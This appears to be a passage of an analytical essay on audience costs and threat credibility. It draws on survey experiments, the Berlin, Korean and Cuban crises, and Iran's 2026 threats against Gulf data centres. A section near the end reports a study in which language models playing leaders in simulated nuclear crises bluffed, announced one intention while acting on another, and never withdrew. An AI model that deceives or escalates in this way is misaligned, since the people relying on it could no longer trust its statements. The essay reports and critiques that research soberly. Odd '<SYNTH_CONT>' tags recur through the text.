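Comparing reactions to an empty threat with reactions to staying out may measure more than dislike of a leader breaking his word. Some people disapprove of threatening force at all, and would rate the president lower even if he carried out the threat. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, designed an experiment to separate punishment for belligerence from punishment for inconsistency. They found that people differ in which of the two they punish, so a leader's audience cost depends heavily on who supports him. Nomikos (2019), in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, reports that in their research liberals cared less about inconsistency than conservatives did.

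A leader with dovish supporters may lose approval as soon as he makes a threat, and lose little more by abandoning it. The initial loss does not commit him to carrying out the threat, because he suffers it whether or not he follows through.

In Levy and colleagues' sample, a president who threatened and then fought did as well as one who stayed out (53% and 51%), which suggests that belligerence was not the main problem. But these averages may hide a division, with hawks who liked the threat cancelling out doves who hated it.

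Whether people punish a leader for backing down also depends on whether they wanted the threatened action. *Public Support for Economic and Military Coercion and Audience Costs* reports a December 2011 experiment in which 657 American adults read that Kazakhstan had invaded Uzbekistan and that the president had promised either economic sanctions or American troops. In one version, Kazakhstan had supported anti-American terrorist groups and stood to gain uranium suitable for nuclear weapons. In the other, its victory would pose no threat to American security. Respondents then rated the president from 0 to 10.

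When the crisis posed no threat to the United States, a president who followed through on sanctions scored about 7.1 and one who followed through on sending troops scored about 5.0. Respondents did not punish a president for backing out of sending troops to such a crisis, but they heavily punished retreat from sanctions. Across both versions of the crisis, carrying out sanctions scored 7.2 and abandoning them 3.8, while carrying out military action scored 6.0 and abandoning it 4.8. These gaps compare retreat with following through rather than with making no threat, so they are not audience costs in the strict sense, but they suggest that a public will forgive a leader for dropping a plan it never liked. According to the same work, Obama, David Cameron and François Hollande all signalled in 2013 that they would intervene in Syria after a chemical attack, but none did, and none suffered a significant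 backlash at home.

Nomikos goes further, drawing on research with Nicholas Sambanis. If voters punish empty threats to protect their country's reputation, they should not much mind when a foreign leader makes one. Nomikos and Sambanis gave some American respondents the usual story about the president and others the same story about the leader of a named foreign country. Both groups disapproved when the leader backed down. In a further experiment, perceived incompetence accounted for a 28% drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. Nomikos defines competence as the ability to achieve the result the audience wants or expects. He concludes that earlier studies mistook disappointment with the leader's performance for anger at a broken promise.

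The foreign-leader test is good evidence that reputation isn't the whole explanation. The audience cost could still be real, because a president who loses votes for an empty threat has the same reason to avoid one whatever his voters' motives. The argument about competence is a stronger objection to audience costs, because if approval depends on whether the public likes the result, a leader can safely abandon a threat that the public never wanted him to carry out. Nomikos cites a poll in which only 12% of Americans would support a "preemptive" attack on Iran, and infers that they would not punish Trump for threatening one and doing nothing.

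### The objection from history

Snyder and Borghard searched the crises since 1945 for audience costs and found hardly any. They looked for cases that should have favoured the theory, such as a clear ultimatum by a democracy backed by a show of force. They found no clear case in which a public opposed military action, heard its leader threaten it anyway, and then punished him for not following through, which would have been the best evidence. They class the Suez crisis of 1956 as a case where a democratic leader backed down and his public did not punish him. In the Iran hostage crisis the public did punish the leader, but that alone does not show whether people objected to the empty threat or to the policy.

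One reason for the scarcity is that leaders seldom commit themselves clearly. Snyder and Borghard cite a study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no threat that created a commitment the speaker did not already have. Leaders who issued unambiguous ultimatums were almost always resolved to fight anyway.

The other reason is that publics care more about policy than about consistency. In 1898 Britain and France confronted each other over Fashoda, a post on the upper Nile. The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his government's uncompromising letters to Paris, which looks like an attempt to make it harder for himself to back down. But the British public was already furious at France, and members of his cabinet were pressing him to stand firm. Snyder and Borghard conclude that public anger produced the commitment, and that the public would have punished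 Salisbury for giving way even if he had published nothing. They also argue that people can resent a national humiliation even when their leader has made no threat.

Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying a dozen great-power crises. According to the encyclopaedia article *Audience cost*, he found no evidence of audience costs in any of them.

Defenders of the theory can answer that selection would leave the same record even if audience costs were large. In Trager and Vavreck's survey, the president lost 15 points even after making the looser statement, so a vague threat reduces the penalty without removing it. Experiments by Tomz and by Levy and colleagues held the final policy outcome constant and still found a penalty.

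Snyder and Borghard reply that selection cannot explain everything, because leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats and the consequences can be observed. They also doubt that a survey resembles politics. A survey shows every respondent the threat and the retreat together, whereas real news coverage may mention the original threat in passing or not at all. Trager and Vavreck accept that the missing political context limits how far their results apply. The experiments give good reason to think that many people dislike empty threats when they notice them, but the historical work makes it doubtful that this dislike often decides a crisis.

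### What leaders expect

Audience costs can influence leaders only if they expect them. In the summer of 2006, Tomz and three students invited all 646 members of the British House of Commons to an interview. Of the 75 who agreed, 47 took part in a version of the invasion experiment with a British prime minister. Among the 27 who read about an empty threat, 59% expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15% of the 20 who read that the prime minister stayed out. With so few people, the true gap could be anywhere from 19 to 66 points, rather than the 44 observed, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

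The interviews gave less support to the idea that democracies have a special advantage. When asked whether a democratic leader or a dictator was more likely to lose power after backing down, 46% of the MPs chose the democrat, 32% chose the dictator, and 22% saw no difference. Some pointed out that a dictator has nobody to share the blame with and depends on looking strong. Others said that losing office is worse for a dictator, who may be killed, while a defeated prime minister can retire. Surveys of ordinary citizens reveal little about the officials and generals a dictator has to fear.

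### Which premises survive

The public often punishes leaders who back down, but not always. American respondents have repeatedly marked down presidents by roughly 11 to 24 points for making a threat and then retreating without explanation. The penalty is largest when the threat was specific. It can disappear when the leader gives a good reason or when people did not want the threatened action.

The premise that the public notices the threat and the retreat remains largely untested, because the experimenters told respondents about both. There is some evidence that leaders care about the public's reaction, since British MPs expected voters to react badly. But expecting disapproval in an interview is different from going to war to avoid it, and Snyder and Borghard found few leaders whose decisions depended on that concern. The experimenters questioned no foreign officials, so they did not test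 the remaining premise, that the rival believes the public will notice a retreat and the leader will care.

Tomz, Trager and Vavreck, and Levy and colleagues all asked about a president who promised to help a country under attack. A preventive strike on a laboratory or data centre would instead start the violence, and the public might well be relieved if the leader backed down. The public would probably hold a leader to such a threat only if it already wanted the strike.

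## How rival governments judge a threat

Officials who receive a threat can judge it by much more than its wording. They can count the speaker's missiles, watch his troops, ask what he would lose by giving way and look up what he did the last time somebody defied him. They also already have opinions about him. For audience-cost theory to hold, they must also consider how his own public would treat him if he backed down, and give that enough weight to change their minds.

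*How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), which the Harvard political scientist Kertzer wrote with Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo, compared several of these cues. The researchers described disputes between invented countries, varied the countries' features at random, and asked people which side would stand firm. Americans relied heavily on each side's military strength, stakes, signals and past behaviour. Members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, gave similar answers. A threat is therefore one cue among several, and a rival can discount it if the country making it seems weak or indifferent.

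### Whether the target expects the speaker to be punished

The experiments on audience costs by Tomz and others asked citizens about their own leader, whereas Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked citizens of the threatened country about the other side's leader. In October 2025 they recruited 1,404 Americans through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research. Respondents read about a dispute set in 2035, in which Country A wanted an American military base removed from Country B, a neighbouring rival. The scenario is similar to Iran's threats against American bases in the Middle East.

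In about half the versions, A's leader threatened to remove the base by force unless the United States withdrew it. In the rest, he made no threat. The researchers also varied whether A was a democracy or a dictatorship, which gave four groups of 336 to 366 people. They randomised A's location too, because respondents might otherwise have pictured a democracy in Europe and a dictatorship in the Middle East.

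Respondents first said how likely A was to attack if the base stayed. A threat made them more likely to expect an attack, by 21.8 percentage points when A was a democracy and 23.7 points when it was a dictatorship. Respondents then learned that the United States had said it would keep the base and that A had done nothing. They judged whether A's people would approve of how their leader had handled the dispute. The share expecting approval was 28.6 points lower after an empty threat than after no threat.

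This is direct evidence for the premise that the earlier experiments left untested. Americans expect a foreign public to punish an empty threat. They may even overestimate the punishment, since the penalty in Tomz's experiment was only 16 points, but the two scenarios differ too much for a close comparison.

The experiment doesn't show that the expected punishment made the threat believable. A threat also tells the hearer what the speaker wants, and backing down could embarrass the speaker abroad as well as at home. To isolate the effect of punishment at home, researchers would have to tell some respondents that A's public would forgive a retreat and others that it would not, then compare how seriously each group took the threat. Takei and colleagues also asked respondents directly about A's public, and someone who had never thought about A's voters could still give a sensible answer.

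The respondents were also ordinary citizens, not the officials who decide how to answer a threat, though this may matter less than it appears to. Kertzer examined 162 pairs of experimental results, each comparing political elites with the public on the same test, and concluded that scholars exaggerate the differences between the two groups. A bigger problem is that the respondents had little to read. In separate work, Kertzer and others found that adding detail to a scenario shrinks the effect of whatever the researchers are varying. The effects may therefore be smaller among national security advisers, who get far more detail than the Prolific respondents did.

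Evidence from actual leaders gives the theory less support. President John F. Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba on television in October 1962, which should have made it very damaging for him politically to back down. But as Takei and colleagues acknowledge, historical work suggests that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, either gave American domestic politics little thought or did not understand how it constrained Kennedy. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles anyway, but he had other good reasons to, including American naval superiority around Cuba and the danger of nuclear war.

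Senders and receivers can also disagree about signals that cost money. Takei and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Quek in which determined senders were more likely to pay an extra cost to prove their resolve, but receivers did not find their threats more credible as a result. Quek has since pointed out that policymakers who send costly signals rarely explain them by the logic of sinking costs. If they don't think in those terms, their counterparts abroad may not either.

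### Words and actions in the Berlin crisis

In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) used American government records to study how Soviet threats affected the United States during the Berlin crisis. From 1958 to 1963, the Soviet Union tried to force the Western powers out of West Berlin, which lay more than 100 miles inside Communist territory. The American records of the crisis are now almost completely open, and they contain Soviet officials' public statements, their private statements to American diplomats, and the White House's interpretations of both.

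The researchers collected 10,715 translated public statements, 3,977 State Department documents (mostly cables recording private conversations) and 3,726 White House documents. They read a sample from each collection and marked the passages that expressed Soviet willingness to use force. They then trained a statistical model on those examples and used it to classify the rest. To track actions, they went through 1,601 *New York Times* articles and found 91 hostile events. Of these, 81 were small incidents in which Communist forces detained or held up military convoys and transports. The other ten included seven nuclear or missile tests and the building of the Berlin Wall.

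They then tested whether the White House recorded more concern about Soviet resolve in weeks with more threats or hostile acts. In a typical week, it produced about 2.5 documents expressing such concern. In the April 2018 manuscript, one extra hostile act raised that number by 12% to 15% over the long run. For threats from senior officials, one extra private threat raised it by 5% to 8%. One extra public threat raised it by 2% to 3%, which the researchers could not distinguish from no effect. About three extra hostile acts, or five to eight extra private threats, therefore led to one more such document.

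Audience-cost theory predicts nearly the opposite order, with public statements at or near the top and private ones at the bottom. Katagiri and Min attribute the result to noise in the public statements. Soviet leaders spoke publicly to their own citizens, East Germans, allies and neutral countries as well as to Washington, and they told each audience something different. Outside the peak of the crisis, private statements by senior officials averaged 0.46 and public ones 0.31 on the model's scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a clear willingness to use force. The public statements also varied more, so an American official who read a fierce speech had probably seen several mild ones that week.

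A public threat cannot convince a rival leader that the speaker is committed to acting on it if that leader never reads it, and the US president was also busy with other things. Of the 172 National Security Council meetings between 1958 and Kennedy's death in November 1963, only 13 explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin.

The study counted documents, so its results reflect attention as much as belief, and the number of memoranda does not show whether a president was convinced. Private threats and detained convoys also create paperwork automatically, because an embassy must report them and someone in Washington must reply, whereas nobody has to answer a radio broadcast. Because the study relies on timing, it cannot rule out that the same dispute produced both the private threats and the American concern. Still, the results make it hard to claim that public threats had a large effect on the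 White House, even in a crisis where officials had strong reasons to pay attention to them.

June to November 1961 would have been the best period for testing the effect of public statements, because a leader is most likely to commit himself publicly at the height of a crisis. In those months, Khrushchev issued an ultimatum, the Berlin Wall went up, and Soviet and American tanks faced each other 100 yards apart. The hostility of senior officials' public statements rose from 0.31 to 0.37, but these statements stayed milder and more varied than the private ones. The period covers only 22 or 23 weeks, too few to estimate what effect the statements had.

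The Berlin crisis also offers evidence on whether an empty threat makes the next one less credible. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave Berlin, but he withdrew the ultimatum by the following May. When he issued another in 1961, Kennedy went on television to talk about nuclear war and fallout shelters. Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) argues from this crisis and others that leaders judge a threat by the rival's present power and interests and pay little attention to whether it kept its word before. This argument fits poorly with the experiment in which Americans and Israeli legislators put weight on past behaviour. People may say that a rival's record matters and then ignore it when the rival has nuclear weapons and a strong interest in the outcome.

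Actions can be misread as well. On the night of 24 October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Nixon administration put American forces around the world on higher alert to warn off the Soviet Union. The alert baffled Soviet leaders. According to Katagiri and Min, many of them decided that President Richard Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal, and others did not realise how serious the alert was.

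### What the hearer already believed

Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran an experiment on members of the Knesset, who resemble the people who receive threats much more than the usual survey respondents do. Some legislators read about a leader who tied his hands, others about one who sank costs. Both signals made the leader seem more resolved, to the legislators and to the Israeli public. This is the best experimental evidence that politicians understand costly signals roughly as the theory predicts.

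But the legislators differed a good deal in how credible they found the same signal. Their general outlook on foreign policy explained these differences better than their military or political experience did. A threat's credibility therefore depends partly on who is in office on the other side.

Two people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same signal. In the invented example from earlier, State A threatens to bomb State B's laboratory, and B should comply only if the chance that A is resolute exceeds 40%. Suppose A moves bombers to a forward base, and a resolute A is twice as likely to do this as an irresolute one. An official in B who had put the chance at 30% should raise it to 46% and advise closing the laboratory. A colleague who had put it at 15% should raise it to 26% and advise keeping the laboratory open. Their advice differs because they started with different estimates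 of A's resolve, not because either is biased.

A person engaged in motivated reasoning, by contrast, accepts evidence that suits his beliefs and finds fault with evidence that doesn't. If the second official could not stand the thought of giving way, and so decided that any bluffer would have moved bombers too, his estimate would stay at 15%. More signals of the same kind would not change it, since he could dismiss each one for the same reason.

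Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), in *The Price of Peace*, ran two survey experiments on how the American public read signals from Iran, using the 2015 agreement under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. The people who updated their beliefs most were those who had needed the least reassurance, so the signals pushed hawks and doves further apart. This is surprising, since a costly concession ought to reassure suspicious people most because they have the most room to change their minds.

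Those experiments were about reassurance, so they do not show that hawks and doves read threats in the same lopsided way. They are still relevant because a threat works only if the rival also trusts the promise that giving way will prevent the attack. A hawk in the target government may fully believe the threat, because it confirms his view of the speaker, but reject the promise. He then has no reason to advise giving way, and a fiercer threat would not make him trust the promise.

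Governments judge threats as groups. Kertzer, Tyler Jost, Eric Min and Robert Schub studied 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They estimated how hawkish each of 1,134 decision-makers was, and found that conflictual policies were more likely when hawks dominated the discussion, even after accounting for the president's own views. A new defence secretary could therefore change how a government responds to the same threat.

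Discussion does not reliably correct mistakes either. In three large experiments, Kertzer and other colleagues found that groups were as prone as individuals to several biases that favour conflict. These included reactive devaluation, in which people think less of an offer because an adversary made it, and a tendency to see intention behind what may have been an accident. Mixed groups did about as badly as groups of similar people. A leader who worries that his counterpart will misjudge a threat therefore has little reason to expect the counterpart's advisers to prevent it.

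### Whether democracies are more believable

Fearon expected democracies to signal their intentions more clearly than dictatorships, but Takei and colleagues found no evidence that people believe democracies' threats more. Respondents expected a democratic leader's approval to fall by 27.1 points after an empty threat and a dictator's by 30.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Threats from either kind of government also had about the same effect on whether respondents expected an attack.

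Other studies suggest that democracies may be at a disadvantage. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, respondents judged democracies to be less resolved than autocracies. Renshon, Yarhi-Milo and Kertzer (2023) then surveyed members of the Knesset and six national samples in four democracies for *Democratic Reputations in Crises and War*. People thought considerably better of democracies as fighters in a war than as opponents in a crisis. Such views would make it harder for a democratic leader to avoid a war by making a threat.

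The historical record gives neither democracies nor other states a clear advantage in making threats. *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, by Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser (2012), criticizes the standard databases and then uses records compiled for the purpose to test 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. Democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other states.

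Rivals may give way to a democracy before it makes a threat, and this selection could hide a democratic advantage. Takei and colleagues cite research in which democratic allies helped deter attacks on strategically important partners, so the effect may occur before a crisis begins. But selection cannot explain why their own respondents saw no difference between democracies and dictatorships, because the researchers assigned the threats at random. Americans may assume that a dictator who looks weak is in as much trouble as a president who does. Many of the British MPs Tomz interviewed thought so too.

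### A reputation for irrationality

If carrying out a threat would be ruinous, a leader might try to persuade the rival that he does not weigh consequences as other people do. Nixon called this his "madman theory", according to his aide H. R. Haldeman, and hoped the North Vietnamese would believe he might do anything to end the war. In October 1969 he also ordered a secret worldwide nuclear alert that he meant the Soviet Union to notice, but the Soviets did not press North Vietnam into a settlement.

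A madman, unlike a leader who fears audience costs, needs no extra reason to carry out his threat, so the two ideas must be tested with different evidence. The madman's difficulty is again in assuring the rival that complying will prevent an attack. A leader who might bomb a laboratory in a rage might do so even after the rival has closed it.

Roseanne McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, argues that whether a reputation for madness helps a leader depends on the kind of madness. A leader may have extreme preferences, such as a willingness to lose a city for the sake of a province, or he may be unable to judge the consequences of his actions. Either trait may be limited to one issue or affect all his decisions. She considers extreme preferences about a single issue the most useful in bargaining, because the rival can satisfy the leader on that issue and expect him to behave normally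 afterwards. A leader who seems generally unhinged gives the rival reason to arm itself or to get rid of him. McManus supports the argument with case studies of Adolf Hitler, Nikita Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi, which help explain how such reputations work, but four famous cases cannot show how often the strategy succeeds.

Joshua Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, found in survey experiments that seeming mad can give a leader some advantage over a foreign adversary but loses him support among his own citizens. Like the approval a leader loses among doves for making any threat, this loss does not commit him to carrying out the threat. It may even make the threat less credible, because a rival who sees the leader's own legislature and generals trying to restrain him can reasonably doubt that they would let him go through with it.

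Outsiders usually can't tell whether a leader is irrational or is pretending to be, as the madman theory recommends, to make his threats believable. Once the strategy is famous, rivals will suspect that strange behaviour is an act, and the leader must do stranger and more dangerous things to convince them. The strategy is most plausible when rivals already thought the leader was obsessed with the issue in dispute.

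### China's warnings in 1950

In the autumn of 1950, China warned the United States not to advance into North Korea. China meant it, but Washington did not believe the warning. North Korea had invaded the South in June, and by late September American and other United Nations forces had driven its army back towards the 38th parallel, the pre-war border. On 30 September the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, said publicly that China would not stand by while imperialists invaded its neighbours. South Korean troops crossed the parallel the next day.

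Early on 3 October, Zhou summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, and gave him a more exact message to pass on: China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel, but it would not matter if South Koreans crossed alone. American troops crossed in strength within the week. Chinese forces began entering Korea in large numbers on 19 October, and in late November they attacked and drove the United Nations army out of the North.

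Zhou's private warning was clearer than the public one, as private warnings generally were over Berlin. He named the act, the actor and the response. But the United States had no diplomatic relations with China's new Communist government, so the message had to go through India's ambassador, Panikkar, whom American officials distrusted. President Harry Truman wrote in his memoirs that Panikkar had often sided with the Chinese Communists, and he suspected that the warning was an attempt to influence a coming vote on Korea at the United Nations. Only Mao Zedong, the country's leader, had more authority to speak for China than Zhou, but Zhou's authority did little to persuade the Americans because they distrusted the man who relayed his warning.

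China had also been massing troops near the Korean border since July, and American intelligence knew about the build-up. By the Berlin ranking, such an action should have impressed Washington more than any statement. But a country might also mass troops on its border only to defend itself, or to bluff.

Officials relied instead on their views of China's interests and power. China was poor, exhausted by civil war and short of modern aircraft. It had not intervened in the summer, when the United Nations forces held only a corner of the peninsula and a Chinese attack could have finished them. On 12 October the Central Intelligence Agency judged that full-scale intervention was possible but not probable that year, unless the Soviet Union had decided on a global war, and that the best moment for it had passed. Three days later General Douglas MacArthur, the United Nations commander, told Truman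 there was very little chance of it. The Americans had no plan to invade China, and many assumed that Chinese leaders knew this, but those leaders saw a hostile army advancing towards their border.

Zhou's message was meant to halt the advance, but by the time it arrived Washington was heavily committed, and stopping would have meant giving up a victory that seemed close. MacArthur's orders of 27 September allowed him to operate north of the parallel only if China and the Soviet Union had not entered the North, announced that they would, or threatened to oppose him there. Zhou's message was such a threat. Yet on 9 October, as American troops were crossing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told MacArthur to carry on even if he met Chinese units, as long as he had a reasonable chance of success.

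The Americans had some reason to doubt the warning. Mao's colleagues disagreed about going to war, and he did not make the final decision until 13 October, ten days after the warning. Some historians, notably Chen Jian, think Mao had wider reasons to fight and might have intervened even if the Americans had stopped at the parallel. If so, believing the threat might not have prevented war with China, but it would still have given MacArthur a reason to keep his forces together instead of sending them towards the Chinese border in separate columns.

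Audience costs played little part in this case. Zhou delivered his most specific threat in private, and no American official seems to have asked what would happen to Mao at home if he failed to act. The case shows that a clear threat from a senior official, backed by an army, can fail to sway a government that has already made up its mind. It can't show how often governments disbelieve sincere threats, because historians remember it for the disaster that followed.

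### Language models in crisis simulations

Researchers have begun to cast language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as leaders who receive threats. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. A model could announce one intention and act on another, so its opponent had to judge whether to believe the announcement.

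The models sometimes bluffed, and they reasoned at length about what their opponents believed. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. When both sides found each other credible, the conflict escalated faster, the opposite of what governments hope for when they try to make their threats believable. Even under severe pressure, no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. At most, they reduced the level of violence.

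These results are very weak evidence about governments. The models had no voters or generals to answer to, and nobody died when they escalated. They had also learned from text that very probably includes Schelling, histories of the Cold War and many thrillers, so a model that writes about commitment and credibility may be repeating the theory rather than providing independent evidence for it. Twenty-one games among three models are also a small sample, and a different scenario or set of instructions might have produced more retreats. A simulation in which nobody ever gives way leaves out the outcome that a threat is meant to produce. Real leaders do retreat, as Khrushchev did when he withdrew his first Berlin ultimatum in 1959 and his missiles from Cuba in 1962.

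## Iran's threats against data centres in the Gulf

During the Berlin crisis, the White House paid more attention to detained convoys than to Soviet speeches. In the Gulf in 2026, Iran damaged American data centres on the second day of the war and made most of its threats afterwards. Anyone who later heard an Iranian official threaten a data centre could compare the threat with a recent attack.

### From the first strikes to the latest threats

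The United States and Israel began their campaign on 28 February. According to CNN's *Iran’s top security official vows to inflict ‘economic crisis’*, they killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his top commanders. Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles and drones at neighbouring countries, then blocked the Strait of Hormuz. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes this as a strategy of countering military force with economic harm. Iran targeted refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions as well as military bases.

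Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged, which Help Net Security attributes to debris from a downed drone. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that two of the three "availability zones" in Amazon's UAE region, groups of data centres designed to fail independently, went offline for more than 24 hours. The attacks disrupted banks, ride-hailing platforms and payment processors across the Gulf, and Amazon waived its charges in the region for all of March.

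The IRGC's list of "Iran's new targets" followed later that month. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, counted 29 technology facilities in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE on Iran's expanded target list. On 31 March the IRGC called 18 companies "legitimate targets". It suspected them of supporting American intelligence, according to Simanjuntak, a fellow at the Asia Society. One of the 18 was G42, which leads the Stargate UAE project.

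Two days later Iran claimed to have struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai. w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) reports that Dubai's media office called the claim "fake news", then acknowledged the next day that debris from an interception had fallen on the front of the Oracle building. Bahrain's interior ministry reported fires caused by Iranian attacks on 1 and 5 April, but did not name the companies affected.

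The video threatening Stargate UAE appeared on 3 April. Trump's deadline for reopening the strait was the following Tuesday, which he called "Power Plant Day, and Bridge Day". By 9 April, Small Wars Journal was referring to a "recent ceasefire", though it considered the targets still active.

In June, Rezaei, then a military adviser to the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, told Pleitgen and Otto of CNN that the United States would "enter into a dark corridor" if it resumed fighting. Iran and the United States signed a 14-point agreement that month. The agreement collapsed after Iran fired on tankers it accused of breaching the terms, and the United States reimposed a naval blockade.

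Rezaei became secretary of the Supreme National Security Council in August and renewed the threat on 12 October, in Press TV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026). The Indonesian newspaper Republika's *Iran Ancam Hancurkan Pusat Data dan Fasilitas AI di Teluk* (2026) listed the targets as data centres, communication cables and AI facilities linked to American interests. Rezaei repeated the threat to data centres in the CNN interview published on 29 November.

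| Date in 2026 | Statement | Condition or reason given | What followed, up to early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | IRGC calls 18 companies "legitimate targets" | Suspected support for American intelligence | Iran claimed a strike on Oracle in Dubai, where officials acknowledged only falling debris |
| 3 April | Zolfaghari's video | American attack on Iranian power plants | Ceasefire by 9 April, with no reported strike on Stargate UAE |
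| 12 October | Rezaei to Press TV | A new attack on Iran | No reported strike on a data centre |
| 29 November | Rezaei to CNN | Trump restarts the war | No reported strike on a data centre |

Iran came closest to carrying out one of these threats in early April, after the IRGC named the companies. *Iran Has Found the AI Bubble's Pressure Point*, an opinion column on Johnson's blog, says that Amazon's Bahrain region lost a second zone that month and went completely offline. The Bahraini government's statements neither confirm nor contradict this.

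It is unclear what would trigger the attacks Iran threatened in the autumn. Rezaei promised them if Trump restarts the war, but he also told CNN that the blockade already constitutes war. The United States has continued what it calls limited or defensive strikes. Gulf News' *Iran's stark warning to Trump* reports that on the day CNN published the interview, American forces destroyed an unmanned Iranian vessel that they suspected of laying mines. Iran has not treated any of this as the restart Rezaei described. Because the condition is vague, Iran's leaders can decide later whether they have to act.

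### What the April video contained

The condition in April, an American attack on Iranian power plants, was much narrower. A bombed power station is easy to recognise, so Iran could not easily have denied that the condition had been met. The threatened response also partly matched the offence, because power plants were first on Zolfaghari's list of targets.

W.media quotes Zolfaghari as promising "complete and utter annihilation" for Israel's power plants, energy infrastructure and communications technology, and for similar companies in the region with American shareholders. He did not name Stargate, but the video then showed its site. Headlines combined the words and the pictures into a threat to annihilate that one data centre. This is a fair reading, but Iran could also have hit an Israeli power station or an Oracle office and said that it had done what it promised.

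The pictures contained the most new information. Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens ‘complete and utter annihilation’ of OpenAI's $30B Stargate* (2026) describes a shot of the Earth from space that zooms in on an apparently empty patch of desert on Google Maps. A caption reads "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google", and a night-vision view then shows the whole construction site. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the project later confirmed the location, which was not publicly known. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

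By giving an accurate location, Iran showed that it had identified the site, which it would have to do before attacking. This is harder to fake than a fierce speech, but it did not show that Iran could get a missile through the site's defences or was willing to try. A project covering many square kilometres is also difficult to hide from anyone with access to satellite images.

English-language posts on X spread the video and Zolfaghari's words on the day of its release. Iran and the United States were already negotiating a ceasefire, so Iran did not need social media to reach the White House. Publishing the threat also brought it to people outside the talks.

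To officials in Washington, the video was a warning that Iran would retaliate if the United States bombed the power plants. The map probably alarmed Abu Dhabi more than the speech did, because the UAE could lose its most ambitious technology project over an American decision. Investors learned that Iran might target a company for having American shareholders, whatever the company did. A closing caption said that Iran would do "whatever it takes" to defend the country, which presented the threat to Iranians as self-defence. It is unknown how ordinary Iranians took it.

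### Why the March strikes made the threat more believable

Without the March strikes, the American and Emirati governments could reasonably have doubted whether Iranian drones would get through to a commercial data centre in the Gulf and whether Iran would choose to attack one. The Next Web called the strikes the first known case of a state deliberately targeting commercial data centres in a military campaign, and said they made the threat to Stargate much more credible. As signals, the strikes required more sacrifice from Iran than any video, because they used up weapons and worsened its relations with its neighbours.

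Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in mid-September that the damaged Amazon sites in the UAE and Bahrain were still offline. That month, Johnson writes, Amazon told customers it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or in one of its UAE zones. By the time Rezaei renewed the threat in October, a company could estimate its possible losses from Amazon's experience.

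Still, Amazon's experience is an imperfect guide to what would happen at Stargate. If debris caused the damage in Bahrain, as Help Net Security reports, that site is weak evidence that Iran can hit a chosen target. Tom's Hardware suggested that Iran's hits on Amazon might have been lucky shots that got through the defences, and asked why Iran had not struck Stargate during a month of fighting if it could. Iran may have lacked the means, or it may have seen little military value in an unfinished data centre. It may also have preferred to leave Stargate standing so that it could keep threatening to destroy it.

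Stephen N R (2026), in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*, notes that Gulf countries also showed during the war that they could intercept attacks. He adds that striking civilian technology would damage Iran's relations with its neighbours and invite more international pressure. Iran accepted some of that damage in March, while its leaders were being killed, but it might be less willing to do so again if it had more to lose.

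The March strikes also made the implied assurance less convincing, because Iran had attacked Amazon without first offering it a way to avoid it. An American official who expected Iran to hit data centres in any renewed war would see little reason to spare the power plants for Stargate's sake. Iran's leaders also doubt American promises. Rezaei told CNN he had not answered Vance's letter because Vance had signed the June agreement and Trump had then torn it up.

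### Why an undamaged Stargate proves little

The April threat was meant to protect Iranian power plants. Its success therefore depends on whether the United States would have bombed those plants if Iran had never released the video, not on whether Stargate is still standing.

The United States appears not to have attacked the plants before the ceasefire, but it had reasons to hold back besides Iran's threat against data centres. An attack could have ended the negotiations and would have invited Iranian retaliation against much more than data centres. Trump was also threatening Iran to force it to reopen the strait. After the ceasefire, each government could claim that its threat had made the other give way, but the outcome alone doesn't show whether either claim is true.

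The power plants' survival is only weak evidence that the video affected American decisions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that it did. The observer also thinks the United States had a 90% chance of sparing the plants if the video affected its decisions, and a 70% chance if it did not, because a truce might have come anyway. Learning that the plants survived should raise the observer's estimate that the video mattered from 50% to about 56%.

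Iran threatened to attack Stargate only if the United States bombed the power plants. If that never happened, Iran never had to choose between attacking the site and backing down. Stargate's survival therefore does not show whether Iran was bluffing, or whether Emirati air defences or American warnings deterred it.

Records of American discussions about the power plants would be better evidence, since they might show whether officials cited Stargate as a reason for restraint or ignored it.

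### How Washington, companies and investors responded

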